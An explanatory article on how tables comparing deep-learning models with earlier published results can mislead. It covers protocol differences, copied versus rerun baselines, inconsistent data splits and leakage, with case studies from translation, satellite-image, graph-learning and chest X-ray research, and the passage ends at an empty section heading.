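# Comparing deep-learning models with earlier published results on the same dataset: accuracy, model size and prediction time

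## What a comparison table says and how it is made

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. A programmer chooses the structure of a neural network (its architecture), and a training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, often many millions of them) until its outputs mostly match the known answers in a collection of data. Researchers who propose a new model usually print a table that compares its accuracy, size and speed with those of earlier models on the same public dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, observe that researchers now justify a new machine-learning method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

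The table below is an invented example. Its three models sort photographs of leaves by plant disease.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91.2 | 24 | 12 |
| Model B | 92.0 | 11 | 9 |
| Model C (new) | 93.1 | 8 | 6 |

The table leaves out the facts needed to judge whether model C beats the other two on every count and has a better design, though most readers would conclude both from it.

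The accuracy column here is based on a dataset of 10,000 photographs, each with a correct label. The researchers divide the dataset into three parts, called the split: 8,000 training images from which the model learns, 1,000 validation images for comparing settings, and 1,000 test images reserved for the final score. The metric is the rule for turning the model's answers on the test images into a number. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is about the simplest metric. Model C's 93.1% means it labelled 931 test images correctly, 11 more than model B.

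Models A and B are the baselines, the earlier or simpler models with which the paper compares the new one. Their numbers may come from a new run or from an older paper. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Another seed would have produced a slightly different model C, which might have scored 92.7%. The protocol is every choice besides the model that affects the score: the split, the resizing of the images, the length of training, the confidence at which the program reports a disease, and the scoring code.

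A public dataset with a task and a scoring rule becomes a benchmark once researchers use it to compare models. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) requires that a community has adopted the combination as its shared framework. Freiesleben and Zezulka also count a public leaderboard, which ranks models by score, among a benchmark's components.

The score on 1,000 test photographs estimates how the model would do on leaves outside the dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate sound. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single population. There must also be enough of them for the average error on the test set to be close to the average error over the whole population. Weaker versions of these conditions are often enough.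 For example, using one test set repeatedly does not always spoil the estimate, though it can widen the margin of error considerably. Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate applies only to the population that supplied the photographs, and leaves from another region, photographed with another camera, may belong to a different population.

### What the score depends on

A compact notation helps to keep track of all this. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, write the reported score as

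s = S(f, π; D)

where f is the trained model, π the protocol, D the dataset and S the scoring procedure. Their π has five parts: the split, the way of training the main body of the network, the decision threshold, the metric, and calibration, which adjusts the model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Other fields would need a longer or a different list. The score has three inputs, and a row of a table usually names one of them.

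Suppose that B's authors and C's authors used the same leaf dataset but different protocols, π_B and π_C. The difference between the two rows is then

S(C, π_C; D) − S(B, π_B; D)

Adding and subtracting the score that B would have reached under C's protocol splits this difference in two:

[S(C, π_C; D) − S(B, π_C; D)] + [S(B, π_C; D) − S(B, π_B; D)]

The first bracket compares the two models under one protocol, and the second compares the two protocols on model B. The table gives only their sum, 1.1 points. Separating the two parts requires running B under π_C. If that run gave 92.8%, the change of model would account for 0.3 points and the change of protocol for 0.8. A difference between two rows can be attributed to f only if π and D are the same in both.

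The division into brackets is also not the only one possible. One could equally run C under π_B, and the result might differ, because a training method that suits one network can do little for another. If the results do differ, each figure gives the effect of the model only under its stated protocol.

Two papers that name the same dataset may not keep D fixed, because one name can refer to different sets of data. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, had grown to about 32,000 categories by 2011, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, but researchers who report a result "on ImageNet" typically mean a 1,000-category selection from a 2012 competition.

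### Three claims from one table

Read most narrowly, model C's row means that the trained system, with its particular set of parameters, gets more test images right than B does. Training is then part of f, so the claim stands even if C was trained on more data or started from a network that had already learned from millions of other pictures. Everything between the test image and the score has to match, which means the same test images, prepared in a way that is fair to both models, and the same metric and scoring code. The test images must also have been kept out of both models' training.

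A claim that C's architecture is better requires much more. An architecture does not include its training, so training moves from f to π, and both networks need the same training data, the same pretraining and comparable effort in tuning their settings. Each also needs more than one training run, because the claim is about the models that an architecture tends to produce, and one seed produces only one of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka include architectural choices among the things that benchmark scores can inform, but their three conditions concern the test data and leave the matching of training to the experimenter.

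Someone who has to put a model on a phone needs to know which model is the better choice for that device. That choice depends on the prediction times in the last column and hardly at all on how the models were trained. The times are comparable only if both models ran on the same hardware under the same settings, because latency (the time from input to output) varies with both. The accuracy must belong to the timed version of the model, since a version made smaller for speed may give different answers. The test images should also resemble the pictures that users will take.

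The model with the best score can be the wrong one to use. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that the team that reached the target in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms, and that Netflix never put the result into service. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it.

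### Shared test sets and public leaderboards

Around 1960 several American laboratories were publishing methods for reading handwritten characters by computer, but only the inventors of each method had tested it. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 characters from 50 writers and put them on punched cards. Highleyman later offered to send copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. Orr and Kang report that one method reached 78.4% in its inventors' tests but 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated it and ran it on their own characters. Both the data and the implementation had changed, so the gap has no single cause, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the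 first documented split into training and test data.

The US defence research agency DARPA made the habit official through its funding. It had grown wary of artificial intelligence after the disappointments of earlier decades. In 1986 its programme manager Charles Wayne began to support speech research under what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a precisely defined task, shared data, and scoring by a neutral body, the national standards institute NIST. A prototype of TIMIT, a speech dataset from this programme with recordings of 630 speakers, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already split into training and test parts. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, had opened a public repository of datasets.

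Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an early web leaderboard for this set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. *Datasets* reprints the list as it stood in February 1999, with errors ranging from 12.0% for a linear classifier down to 0.7%. Many rows include a note on the protocol in brackets. A small network with 300 hidden units had an error of 4.7% on the plain images and 1.6% on images with the slant of the digits straightened. Enlarging the same kind of network to 1,000 hidden units, without straightening, reduced the error only to 4.5%. A reader who didn't see the notes would have credited the architecture with a gain that came almost entirely from preparing the images.

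Competitions dealt with part of this problem by fixing more of π. In the yearly ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, all entrants used identical training images, and the organisers scored them on one shared set of test images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. Netflix went further and kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

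For image classifiers, the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* partly explains why we can learn about performance on other datasets from a comparison on one. The ranking of models carries over to a surprising degree, although the scores do not. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet, trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, and found the same ranking. The order of rows in a carefully made table therefore deserves more trust than the numbers in them. The essay does not extend this conclusion to language models. They are trained on huge collections of web text, outsiders cannot be sure what test material those collections include, and a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

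For several years the main place to look up such rankings was Papers with Code, a free website that Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started in 2018. It linked papers to their code and collected their results into leaderboards, one for each pairing of task and dataset. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, Facebook acquired the site in December 2019 and it closed on 24 July 2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, consider some of its content permanently lost, including old benchmark tables and many links to independent implementations that people other than the papers' authors had contributed.

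Nothing has fully replaced the old site. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, announced a successor the day after the closure. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company launched a system in which a benchmark dataset has its own leaderboard, which collects scores from the pages of individual models. The system keeps a version history of every change. Its coverage is narrower than the old site's. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its platform, whereas the old site took results from anywhere.

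A second successor is closer to the original. In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team relaunched Papers with Code under its old name at a new address. Niels (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the site had about 3,000 results one week after the launch. The site accepts work published outside the usual paper archives, and some of its leaderboards now have more than one metric. The object detection leaderboard lists frames per second beside accuracy, so readers can at least consider speed when choosing a model for a device.

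Individual fields have also begun to build their own leaderboards. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on networks that learn from graphs (data made of points and links), far more than volunteers had gathered by hand. Ritzert concedes that, despite several checks, the same ranking may include results from different evaluation protocols, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are compatible. Such a leaderboard keeps the name of D constant but lets π vary from row to row, as a table in a paper can.

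### How often papers claim the top row

A result that beats all earlier ones is called "state of the art". In *Position*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large conferences for that phrase and its abbreviations.

| Conference | 2021 (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53.3 | 41.2 |
| AAAI (general AI) | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25.0 | 27.7 |
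| ICLR (machine learning) | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| ACL (language) | 32.7 | 19.7 |

Overall, the phrase appears in 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts from 2025, or 29%. The share was 33% in 2021, so the habit has, if anything, weakened slightly, although the number of such papers has doubled because the conferences have grown. This count wrongly includes abstracts that report the failure of "state-of-the-art models" at some task, and it misses those that make the claim in other words, such as "the best performance to date".

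Oh also examined how much a first place means when it rests on an average over many tasks or datasets. Oh took pairs of leading models from ten public leaderboards and applied three fairly lenient tests to each pair: whether the gap was more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of them were removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a collection of exam questions for language models to 75% on one of the time-series rankings. Most of these pairs do not include the top model, so the figures are not a failure rate for published claims. They suggest, however, that a better average is often weak evidence of the broader superiority that readers take "state of the art" to mean.

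## Copied numbers and rerun baselines

A number in a baseline row is either copied from an earlier paper or obtained by rerunning the earlier model for the new paper. In the leaf example, model C leads B's copied 92.0% by 1.1 points but its rerun 92.8% by only 0.3. The 0.3-point lead assumes that B was rerun carefully. If B had been trained with settings that suit C and had reached only 91.0%, C's lead would have grown to 2.1 points.

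A copied number can distort the comparison in either direction, because B may have used an easier or harder protocol than C. Readers of C usually can't tell which without opening B. Errors in a rerun more often favor C's model, because bugs, short training and unsuitable settings tend to lower the baseline's score, and researchers have little incentive to look for these problems in a competitor's model.

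A compromise is to download B's trained parameters (its weights) and score them with the same code as C. This keeps B's original training, but it works only if B's authors have released the weights. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, checked 152 papers on models pretrained on satellite and aerial images and found no released weights for 59 of them (39%). Of these, 29 had public code, so another team could at least retrain the model. For the other 30, a team would have to rebuild the model from its description, and might understandably copy the published score instead.

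### How often translation researchers copied scores

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) is a hand-annotated survey of 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. It includes papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title that compared the translation quality of at least two systems.

Most of these papers measured quality with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU depends on how the scoring program splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues rescored one system's unchanged output under different text processing, and the score changed by up to 2.9 points. SacreBLEU, a free program released in 2018, standardizes these choices and prints a signature that records them, so scores with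 the same signature are comparable.

The annotators recorded six things about each paper:

- which automatic metrics it used
- whether people had also judged the translations
- whether the authors had tested the differences for statistical significance
- whether they compared their system with scores copied from earlier work
- whether they had used SacreBLEU
- if they had copied scores, whether all the compared systems had used exactly the same training, validation and test data, prepared in the same way

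The annotators found most of the answers in each paper's description of its experiments, but they also had to look up the earlier papers to compare the data. They counted a score as copied only if there was evidence, so the count leaves out papers whose authors copied scores without saying so. However, they counted a paper even if it had only one copied comparison.

Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers compared their systems with copied scores, and 38.5% drew conclusions about a method by comparing systems built on different data. Both percentages are of all 218 papers from those two years, but Marie and colleagues checked the data only in papers that had copied scores. This implies that almost every paper that copied a score also compared systems built on different data.

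"Different" is defined strictly here. Two systems that use the same collection of texts still count as different if their authors removed sentences above different lengths or split words into pieces in different ways. Marie and colleagues left out doubtful cases and papers that set out to study the effect of data, and they regard their estimate as a lower bound. They say that the comparisons cannot support the papers' conclusions, but they do not say that those conclusions are false, and a new method might well have won on identical data.

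In the same two years, 38 papers (17.4%) had all the faults that the survey tracked. They reported only BLEU, copied at least some of the scores, did not use SacreBLEU, tested nothing for significance and compared systems built on different data. Copying a score rules out the usual significance tests, because they compare two systems' translations of the same sentences and someone who copies a score has only the score. SacreBLEU standardises the scoring but would not have removed the differences in training data. Some papers also misused it by comparing its scores with scores from other programs.

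These shares are old and cover only one group of conferences, and there is less evidence for later papers. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) examined which metrics 345 more recent translation papers used and how they computed them, but not whether they copied scores. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, but only 10 explicitly described how they combined sentence results into one score for the test set. Six of those pooled the whole test set, three averaged over repeated random samples of it, and one averaged over sentences. Anyone who copies a score from the remaining papers has to guess which method they used.

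In the later article *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, Marie reported the same misuse in evaluations of much larger systems. The examples are OpenAI's language model GPT-3, its speech model Whisper, and the translation model No Language Left Behind. The article has no new count, so we can't say whether copying in translation research has become more or less common since 2020.

### Disagreements over satellite-image models

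Corley and colleagues measured how far papers disagree about the score of the same model, which is closer to a consequence of the practice that the translation survey counted. They used language models to extract 11,488 results from their 152 papers, which date from 2019 to 2025. They grouped results that matched in model, benchmark, metric, share of the training data and method of adapting the model to the task. These methods include fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained network on the new task, and linear probing, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a simple final layer.

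They dropped generic baselines. They also dropped object detection benchmarks, because papers in that area use one name for several different metrics. This left 252 groups with scores from at least two papers. The spread of a group is its highest score minus its lowest.

| Spread within a group | Number of groups | Share of the 252 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 47 | 18.7 |
| 10 points or more | 18 | 7.1 |
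| More than 20 points | 6 | 2.4 |

For comparison, Corley and colleagues estimate that changing the seed usually shifts results by about one point. Among papers from major venues only, 21 of 106 groups had a spread of at least 5 points, so weak journals and workshops do not explain the gaps.

The median spread was just 0.1 points, but copying may explain part of this agreement, because a team that copies another team's score adds a report to the group without adding any disagreement. Corley and colleagues make this point about Scale-MAE, a model that seven papers scored on the same aerial-photograph benchmark. Several of the scores were identical, which does not show that each team repeated the experiment. Without labels for copied and rerun numbers, nobody can tell how many of the 252 groups contain two independent measurements. If copying is common, the share of large disagreements among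 genuine repeats could be well above 18.7%.

CROMA, a model pretrained on radar and optical satellite images, is the clearest example of a large gap. On m-Cashew-Plantation, a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, one paper reports a score of 30.1 for it and another reports 62.2. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that both the predicted and true maps assign to a class, divided by the area that either map assigns to it, averaged over all classes. Two other models show a similar gap on the same benchmark, also under linear probing. The table lists each paper by the name of the model it introduced.

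| Model | Lowest reported mIoU | Highest reported mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 (DOFA paper) | 62.2 (SatDiFuser paper) |
| DOFA | 27.7 (TerraFM paper) | 53.9 (SatDiFuser paper) |
| Satlas | 25.1 (TerraFM paper) | 49.1 (SatDiFuser paper) |

All three models score about twice as high in the SatDiFuser paper as in the paper with the lowest figure. Three separate failures to reproduce a result would be unlikely to produce such similar gaps, so a common cause is more plausible. The obvious candidate is the decoder, the component that turns the network's internal features into a map. SatDiFuser used a decoder called UPerNet, but the papers do not describe their decoders well enough to confirm that the others used the same one.

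The source of a copied number can decide whether a new model appears to beat an earlier one. Suppose a new model scores 45 on this benchmark, for which CROMA's published scores include both 30.1 and 62.2 under the same description. The new model would lead CROMA by about 15 points if its paper copied the first score, but trail by about 17 if it copied the second.

Corley and colleagues do not claim that anyone failed to replicate CROMA's result. A failed replication means that two teams followed the same procedure and got different scores. Showing this would require full details of both procedures, including the decoder, the learning rate, how the test images were cropped and how scores were averaged over classes. The papers leave out some of these details, and the audit relied on the papers without running the models. The 32-point gap could therefore come from a mistake by one team, a poorly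 tuned rerun, or two sound but different experiments reported under the same label. Running CROMA with each candidate decoder would help a lot in identifying the cause.

The labels are also uncertain. Five annotators checked the extraction on 37 of the papers, and a majority agreed with the sampled result in 30 of 35 cases. They disagreed mostly about the protocol or the share of training data, and rarely about the score. Ritzert had the same difficulty when building a leaderboard for graph models. Some of the 252 groups probably mix protocols that a careful reader would have separated.

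Copying can also obscure which model produced a score. One paper in the audit lists a baseline as ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, but its scores match those an earlier paper gave for the smaller ResNet-18. It is unclear which network produced them. Another paper gives the same score for Satlas as an earlier one, without clearly describing the decoder used.

### Reused and conflicting results on graphs

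The most recent evidence comes from research that applies large language models to graphs. A typical task is to sort the papers in a citation network by topic, using both their text and their links. For the October 2026 preprint *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski read several of these studies alongside their released code.

Podstawski compared a block of the main results in the paper that introduced the method KCoT, cell by cell, with the table in the earlier paper that introduced LLaGA. All 32 baseline scores were identical. The KCoT paper states that it adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores were taken from the LLaGA paper. Fresh training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce 32 scores exactly, so copying is by far the most likely explanation.

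This case is mild in one respect, because both papers use the same split and the copied scores therefore refer to the same test data as KCoT's own score. Most of the harm comes from KCoT not saying that the scores were copied, since a reader would naturally but wrongly assume that the baselines had been run for the paper. KCoT also reports no variation between its own runs, so readers can't test whether its lead is larger than chance would produce.

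Podstawski also found papers that report different results for the same method on the same split of PubMed, a citation network of medical papers. The figures are percentages of correct answers. RGLM is another method from 2026.

| Method | Higher reported accuracy (%) | Lower reported accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGPT | 94.23 (KCoT paper) | 81.76 (RGLM paper) | 12.5 |
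| LLaGA | 95.03 (LLaGA paper) | 90.34 (RGLM paper) | 4.7 |

LLaGA beats GraphGPT in both columns, by 0.8 points in one and 8.6 in the other. A new method that scored 92% would beat both baselines if its paper copied the RGLM paper's figures, but lose to both if it copied the higher ones.

The split is the same, so the difference must come from another part of the protocol or from the quality of the runs. The evaluation script released with RGLM uses SBERT, a sentence model, to convert each paper's text into numbers. The higher figures may come from different text features. Podstawski concludes that results are not comparable across papers, but does not claim that any of the methods is unstable.

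In Podstawski's own experiments, a simple classifier that used only word frequencies, with no graph or language model, reached 91.0% on this split, higher than both figures in the RGLM paper. This doesn't show what went differently in that paper, but it suggests that 81.76% is a poor estimate of what GraphGPT can do and would be too easy to beat as a baseline. The paper on the UniGraph model contains an even stranger baseline of 48.42% for a standard graph network that usually reaches about 81.5% on the same benchmark, though with different text features.

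### Whether to copy at all

Marie and colleagues conclude that comparisons with copied scores "must be avoided", but their guideline for authors allows copying where it is inevitable, provided that a tool such as SacreBLEU guarantees that both scores were computed in exactly the same way. They also require identical data for any claim that one method is better than another. Podstawski also accepts copied numbers if the authors mark them and the splits, features and tuning match. Corley and colleagues ask authors to mark every baseline and, if it is copied, to give the source and its protocol.

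Nobody in this dispute defends unmarked copying or would ban copying outright. The disagreement is about how often the conditions for copying can be met. Marie and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment is usually described so incompletely that the only way to ensure comparability is to rebuild the earlier system, which makes copying unnecessary. They did find a few exceptions, including two 2020 papers on translating whole documents that used exactly the same prepared data, which an earlier team had released. If more researchers released their prepared data, one of the main objections to copying would be much weaker.

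The best argument for copying published numbers is that a model's designers usually know which settings suit it and want it to do well. Researchers who rerun it to compare with their own model have neither advantage, and Corley and colleagues list a less generous search for settings in reruns among the possible causes of the gaps they found. On this view, the copied number is the stricter baseline because it shows the earlier model at its best.

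There is some evidence that methods score higher in their own papers than in competitors' papers, but it is limited. Of the seven papers' scores for Scale-MAE, the highest, 95.7%, comes from the paper that introduced it, and the lowest, 78.0%, comes from a competitor's. The LLaGA paper also reports a higher score for its method than the RGLM paper does. But the highest scores for CROMA, DOFA and Satlas on the cashew benchmark all come from a competitor's paper, SatDiFuser. These examples were also taken from lists of unusually large disagreements, so they don't show what usually happens.

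Even if original authors do tune their own models best, the argument covers only training, not scoring. A well-trained translation system still gets a different BLEU score if the text is processed differently. The argument also applies only to numbers from the model's own paper. When KCoT reused LLaGA's table, any row for a method other than LLaGA was already a baseline there, chosen and run (or copied) by people promoting their own method.

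The tuning argument exposes a gap in the translation guideline. Marie and colleagues score a paper's credibility with four questions, on the metrics, significance testing, copied scores and matching data, but none on tuning. A team could rerun a competitor's system with unsuitable settings, on identical data and with SacreBLEU, and still get the top score. Marie and colleagues do say that following their guideline does not guarantee a flawless evaluation, and they note that baselines in translation papers had become stronger over the decade.

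Podstawski's condition that the tuning must match has the opposite problem. It would exclude B's best published score if that score came from a search over far more settings than C's. That is right for a claim about architectures. But someone who claims only that C, as trained, is the better system should compare it with the best available version of B, however much tuning that version received.

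The blog post *Comparing to previous work* (2020) discusses researchers who knowingly follow a poor practice so they can compare their results with earlier papers that did the same. It argues that in most cases they can follow both that practice and a better one, using the better one as the reference point for new experiments. For baselines, this means printing the published and rerun numbers side by side.

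C's authors can also use the published score to test their rerun, by first running B under B's own protocol and checking whether they get the same score. Podstawski checked the code behind the comparisons this way. The table shows the results for GCN, a standard graph network, on three well-known citation benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Published accuracy (%) | Podstawski's rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 | 81.9 |
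| CiteSeer | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| PubMed | 79.0 | 79.2 |

A match like this gives a reader good reason to trust that the code trains and evaluates the model properly. Podstawski points out that the check does not cover some parts of the program, such as the code that loads the other datasets.

In the leaf example, C would first try to reproduce B's 92.0% under B's protocol. If it got 91.9%, it could run B under its own protocol and report the resulting 92.8% with some confidence. If it got 90%, it would need to find out why before going further. The rerun might contain a mistake, or B might have left out an important detail. Corley and colleagues advise reporting such a discrepancy openly rather than quietly replacing the old number with a lower one.

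Sometimes a baseline can't be rerun because the weights are private, the training is too expensive or the original data are no longer available. A copied score, marked as copied, is then better than an empty row, but the claim based on the comparison should be more modest. In the satellite audit, nearly one group in five had a spread of at least 5 points despite matching labels, so in that field a lead of 2 or 3 points over a copied score is weak evidence that the new model is better.

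## Different training and test splits of one dataset

A score copied from an earlier paper is useful for comparison only if both models were tested on the same examples, and two teams that report results on the same dataset may have split it differently.

Suppose the 10,000 leaf photographs show 2,500 plants, four photographs of each, and were taken on five farms over three summers. There are at least six ways to choose the test set.

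| Split | Test photographs | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The 1,000 that the dataset's publishers chose | Depends on how they chose them |
| Fresh random | A new random 1,000 | New photographs of mostly familiar plants |
| Random cross-validation | All 10,000, in five rounds of 2,000 | The same, averaged over five models |
| By plant | All photographs of 250 plants | New plants on the same farms |
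| By time | The last summer | A later season |
| By place | One whole farm | A new farm |

Teams that use the official split all test on the same images. To make a new random split, a team usually pools the published parts and divides the images again. Two teams that both report a random 80/10/10 split therefore have different test images, unless they share the list of test images.

Cross-validation divides the pooled data into equal parts called folds, often five. With five folds, researchers train the model five times, testing on a different fold each time, and average the five scores. Every record is used for testing, which helps when data are scarce. But the folds can be random or can keep each plant's photographs together, so readers can't tell from the term "five-fold cross-validation" alone which kind of test was used.

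Splits by time tend to be harder than random ones. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026), a study of recognizing people by their heartbeats, notes that most studies in its field train and test models within one recording session. Electrode placement and posture may then help a model identify the person. Studies that test on a different session consistently report lower scores.

The validation part can also differ while the test part stays the same. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept the published training and test parts of 36 spreadsheet-like datasets but replaced the single validation part with five-fold cross-validation inside the training data. The average rank of a simple neural network improved from 6.1 to 2.1, although some of that gain may come from averaging the predictions of the five models.

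### Several records from one source

Under a random split with 80% of the photographs in training, each of the other three photographs of a test plant has an 80% chance of landing in the training part. The chance that none of them does is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So about 99% of the test photographs have a sibling that the model has already seen with its label. In general, with m records per source and a share p of the data in training, the proportion is roughly

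1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

Photos of the same plant share a background and usually a diagnosis. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can recognize the plant and repeat its label without having learned much about disease. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information about the test data reaches the model during training or selection. The resulting score measures how well the model classifies new pictures of plants in the training set, but few readers of the table would interpret it that way.

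In medical datasets, related images usually come from the same patient. One brain scan produces many slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues in which randomly splitting slices between the training and test sets inflated test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Photographs of the retina have a milder version of this problem, because a patient's left eye can be in the training set and the right eye in the test set.

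Leakage between training and test sets can make a field appear to have progressed more than it has. On a public set of leukaemia cell images, entrants in the original challenge had modest scores, and later papers reported nearly perfect ones. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that part of the difference may come from later evaluations that split the data by image and let cells from one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

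Readers can't always tell which split a paper used. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) had to infer that a published result came from a random split of short segments. It tested the same model under that split and under a split by patient, so its main comparison does not depend on that inference being correct.

### The Kermany chest X-rays

Vangala and colleagues measured how the split and several other choices affect results on a widely used set of children's chest X-rays that Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. Each image is labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The official release has 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images.

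Sixteen validation images are far too few for choosing settings. Vangala and colleagues therefore made a new validation set from the training images, keeping each patient's images in the same set. They kept the official test set, apart from removing exact duplicates, 26 from the training images and 6 from the test images. This left 4,420 images for training, 770 for validation and 618 for testing.

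They compared nine classifiers: a small network trained from scratch and eight well-known architectures pretrained on other images. In the main comparison, they fine-tuned all layers of the eight pretrained networks, using the same split, image variations and training budget. They trained each model with three seeds.

Their main metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

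The small network reached 0.748, and the pretrained models ranged from 0.893 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.974 for ViT-B/16. Vangala and colleagues state that the scores of the eight pretrained models span only 0.026, but the scores in their table span 0.081. Without the two weakest models, the span is still 0.028. The discrepancy matters because their main argument compares this span with the effects of the protocol.

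One of those effects comes from freezing the pretrained layers, as in linear probing. Switching between freezing and full fine-tuning changed AUROC by 0.044 on average and by 0.103 at most. Vangala and colleagues conclude that this choice mattered more than the architecture. In their table, however, only the largest change exceeds the gap between the best and worst models, and the average change is about half that gap.

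Their evidence that freezing layers can change the models' ranking is stronger. It is clearest in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of pneumonia images and the share of normal images that a model classifies correctly. DenseNet-121 ranked first of the eight models with frozen layers and seventh after fine-tuning, while ResNet-50 rose from fifth to first.

The decision threshold, above which the program reports pneumonia, had a larger effect. Vangala and colleagues compared the default threshold of 0.5 with the one that worked best on the validation images. Balanced accuracy changed by 0.090 on average, more than the 0.060 gap between the best and worst pretrained models. ResNet-50's balanced accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.828 with the same parameters. AUROC would not have changed, because it does not depend on the threshold.

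Even the tuned thresholds did not suit the test images well. Different thresholds would have added a further 0.083 on average, but finding them required the test labels, which a valid evaluation may not use. A calibration correction fitted on the validation images also carried over poorly. It reduced the average error in the models' confidence only from 0.172 to 0.169, and increased the error in 9 of 26 runs.

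A likely reason is that the official test images differ from the rest. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an image came from the training pool or the official test part. It reached an AUROC of 0.697, and 0.898 on normal X-rays alone. It reached 0.503 with shuffled labels, and only 0.542 when telling apart their own training and validation parts. They could not find the cause because the published data do not record how the images were collected.

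In one experiment, they gave a classifier only the properties of each X-ray's image file (dimensions, size, colour mode and compression settings), not the X-ray itself. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool. When trained on that pool and tested on the official test part, it reached 0.496, which is no better than chance. The files of sick and healthy children in the training pool had evidently gone through different processing, and that pattern did not continue in the test part.

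This makes pooling risky. If a team mixes all the images and draws a new random test set, files from the training pool end up in both the new training set and the new test set, so a network might exploit traces of the processing. Vangala and colleagues do not show that any published network did so. A neural network normally receives the pixels and not the file size, but compression can also leave marks in the pixels.

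They place two earlier results beside their own.

| Model | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch (Stephen and colleagues, 2019) | New split of the pooled images | 0.937 |
| Three networks combined (Kundu and colleagues, 2021) | Cross-validation on the pooled images | 0.988 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned (Vangala and colleagues) | Official test part | 0.858 |

The table can't be used to rank the three models because they were tested on different splits. ViT-B/16 scored lowest, 13 points behind the combined networks, but it was tested on images that differ measurably from its training images. For the other two models, the training and test sets both contain images from the training pool. The figures don't show how ViT-B/16 would do on the pooled data, or how the other two would do on the official test.

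The difference in test sets may account for much of the gap. Vangala and colleagues' network, trained from scratch, correctly classifies 88.1% of the pneumonia images and 51.2% of the normal ones in the official test set, an accuracy of about 0.74. Stephen and colleagues also trained from scratch and reported 0.937. The comparison proves little because the networks differ, but their designs are unlikely to explain a 20-point difference. A proper ranking would require running all three models on the official test set with the same rule for choosing the threshold.

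The choice of metric also makes results harder to compare. The same ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 0.858 but a balanced accuracy of 0.811. Since 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia, a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have an accuracy of 0.625 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

### Heartbeats from the same patients

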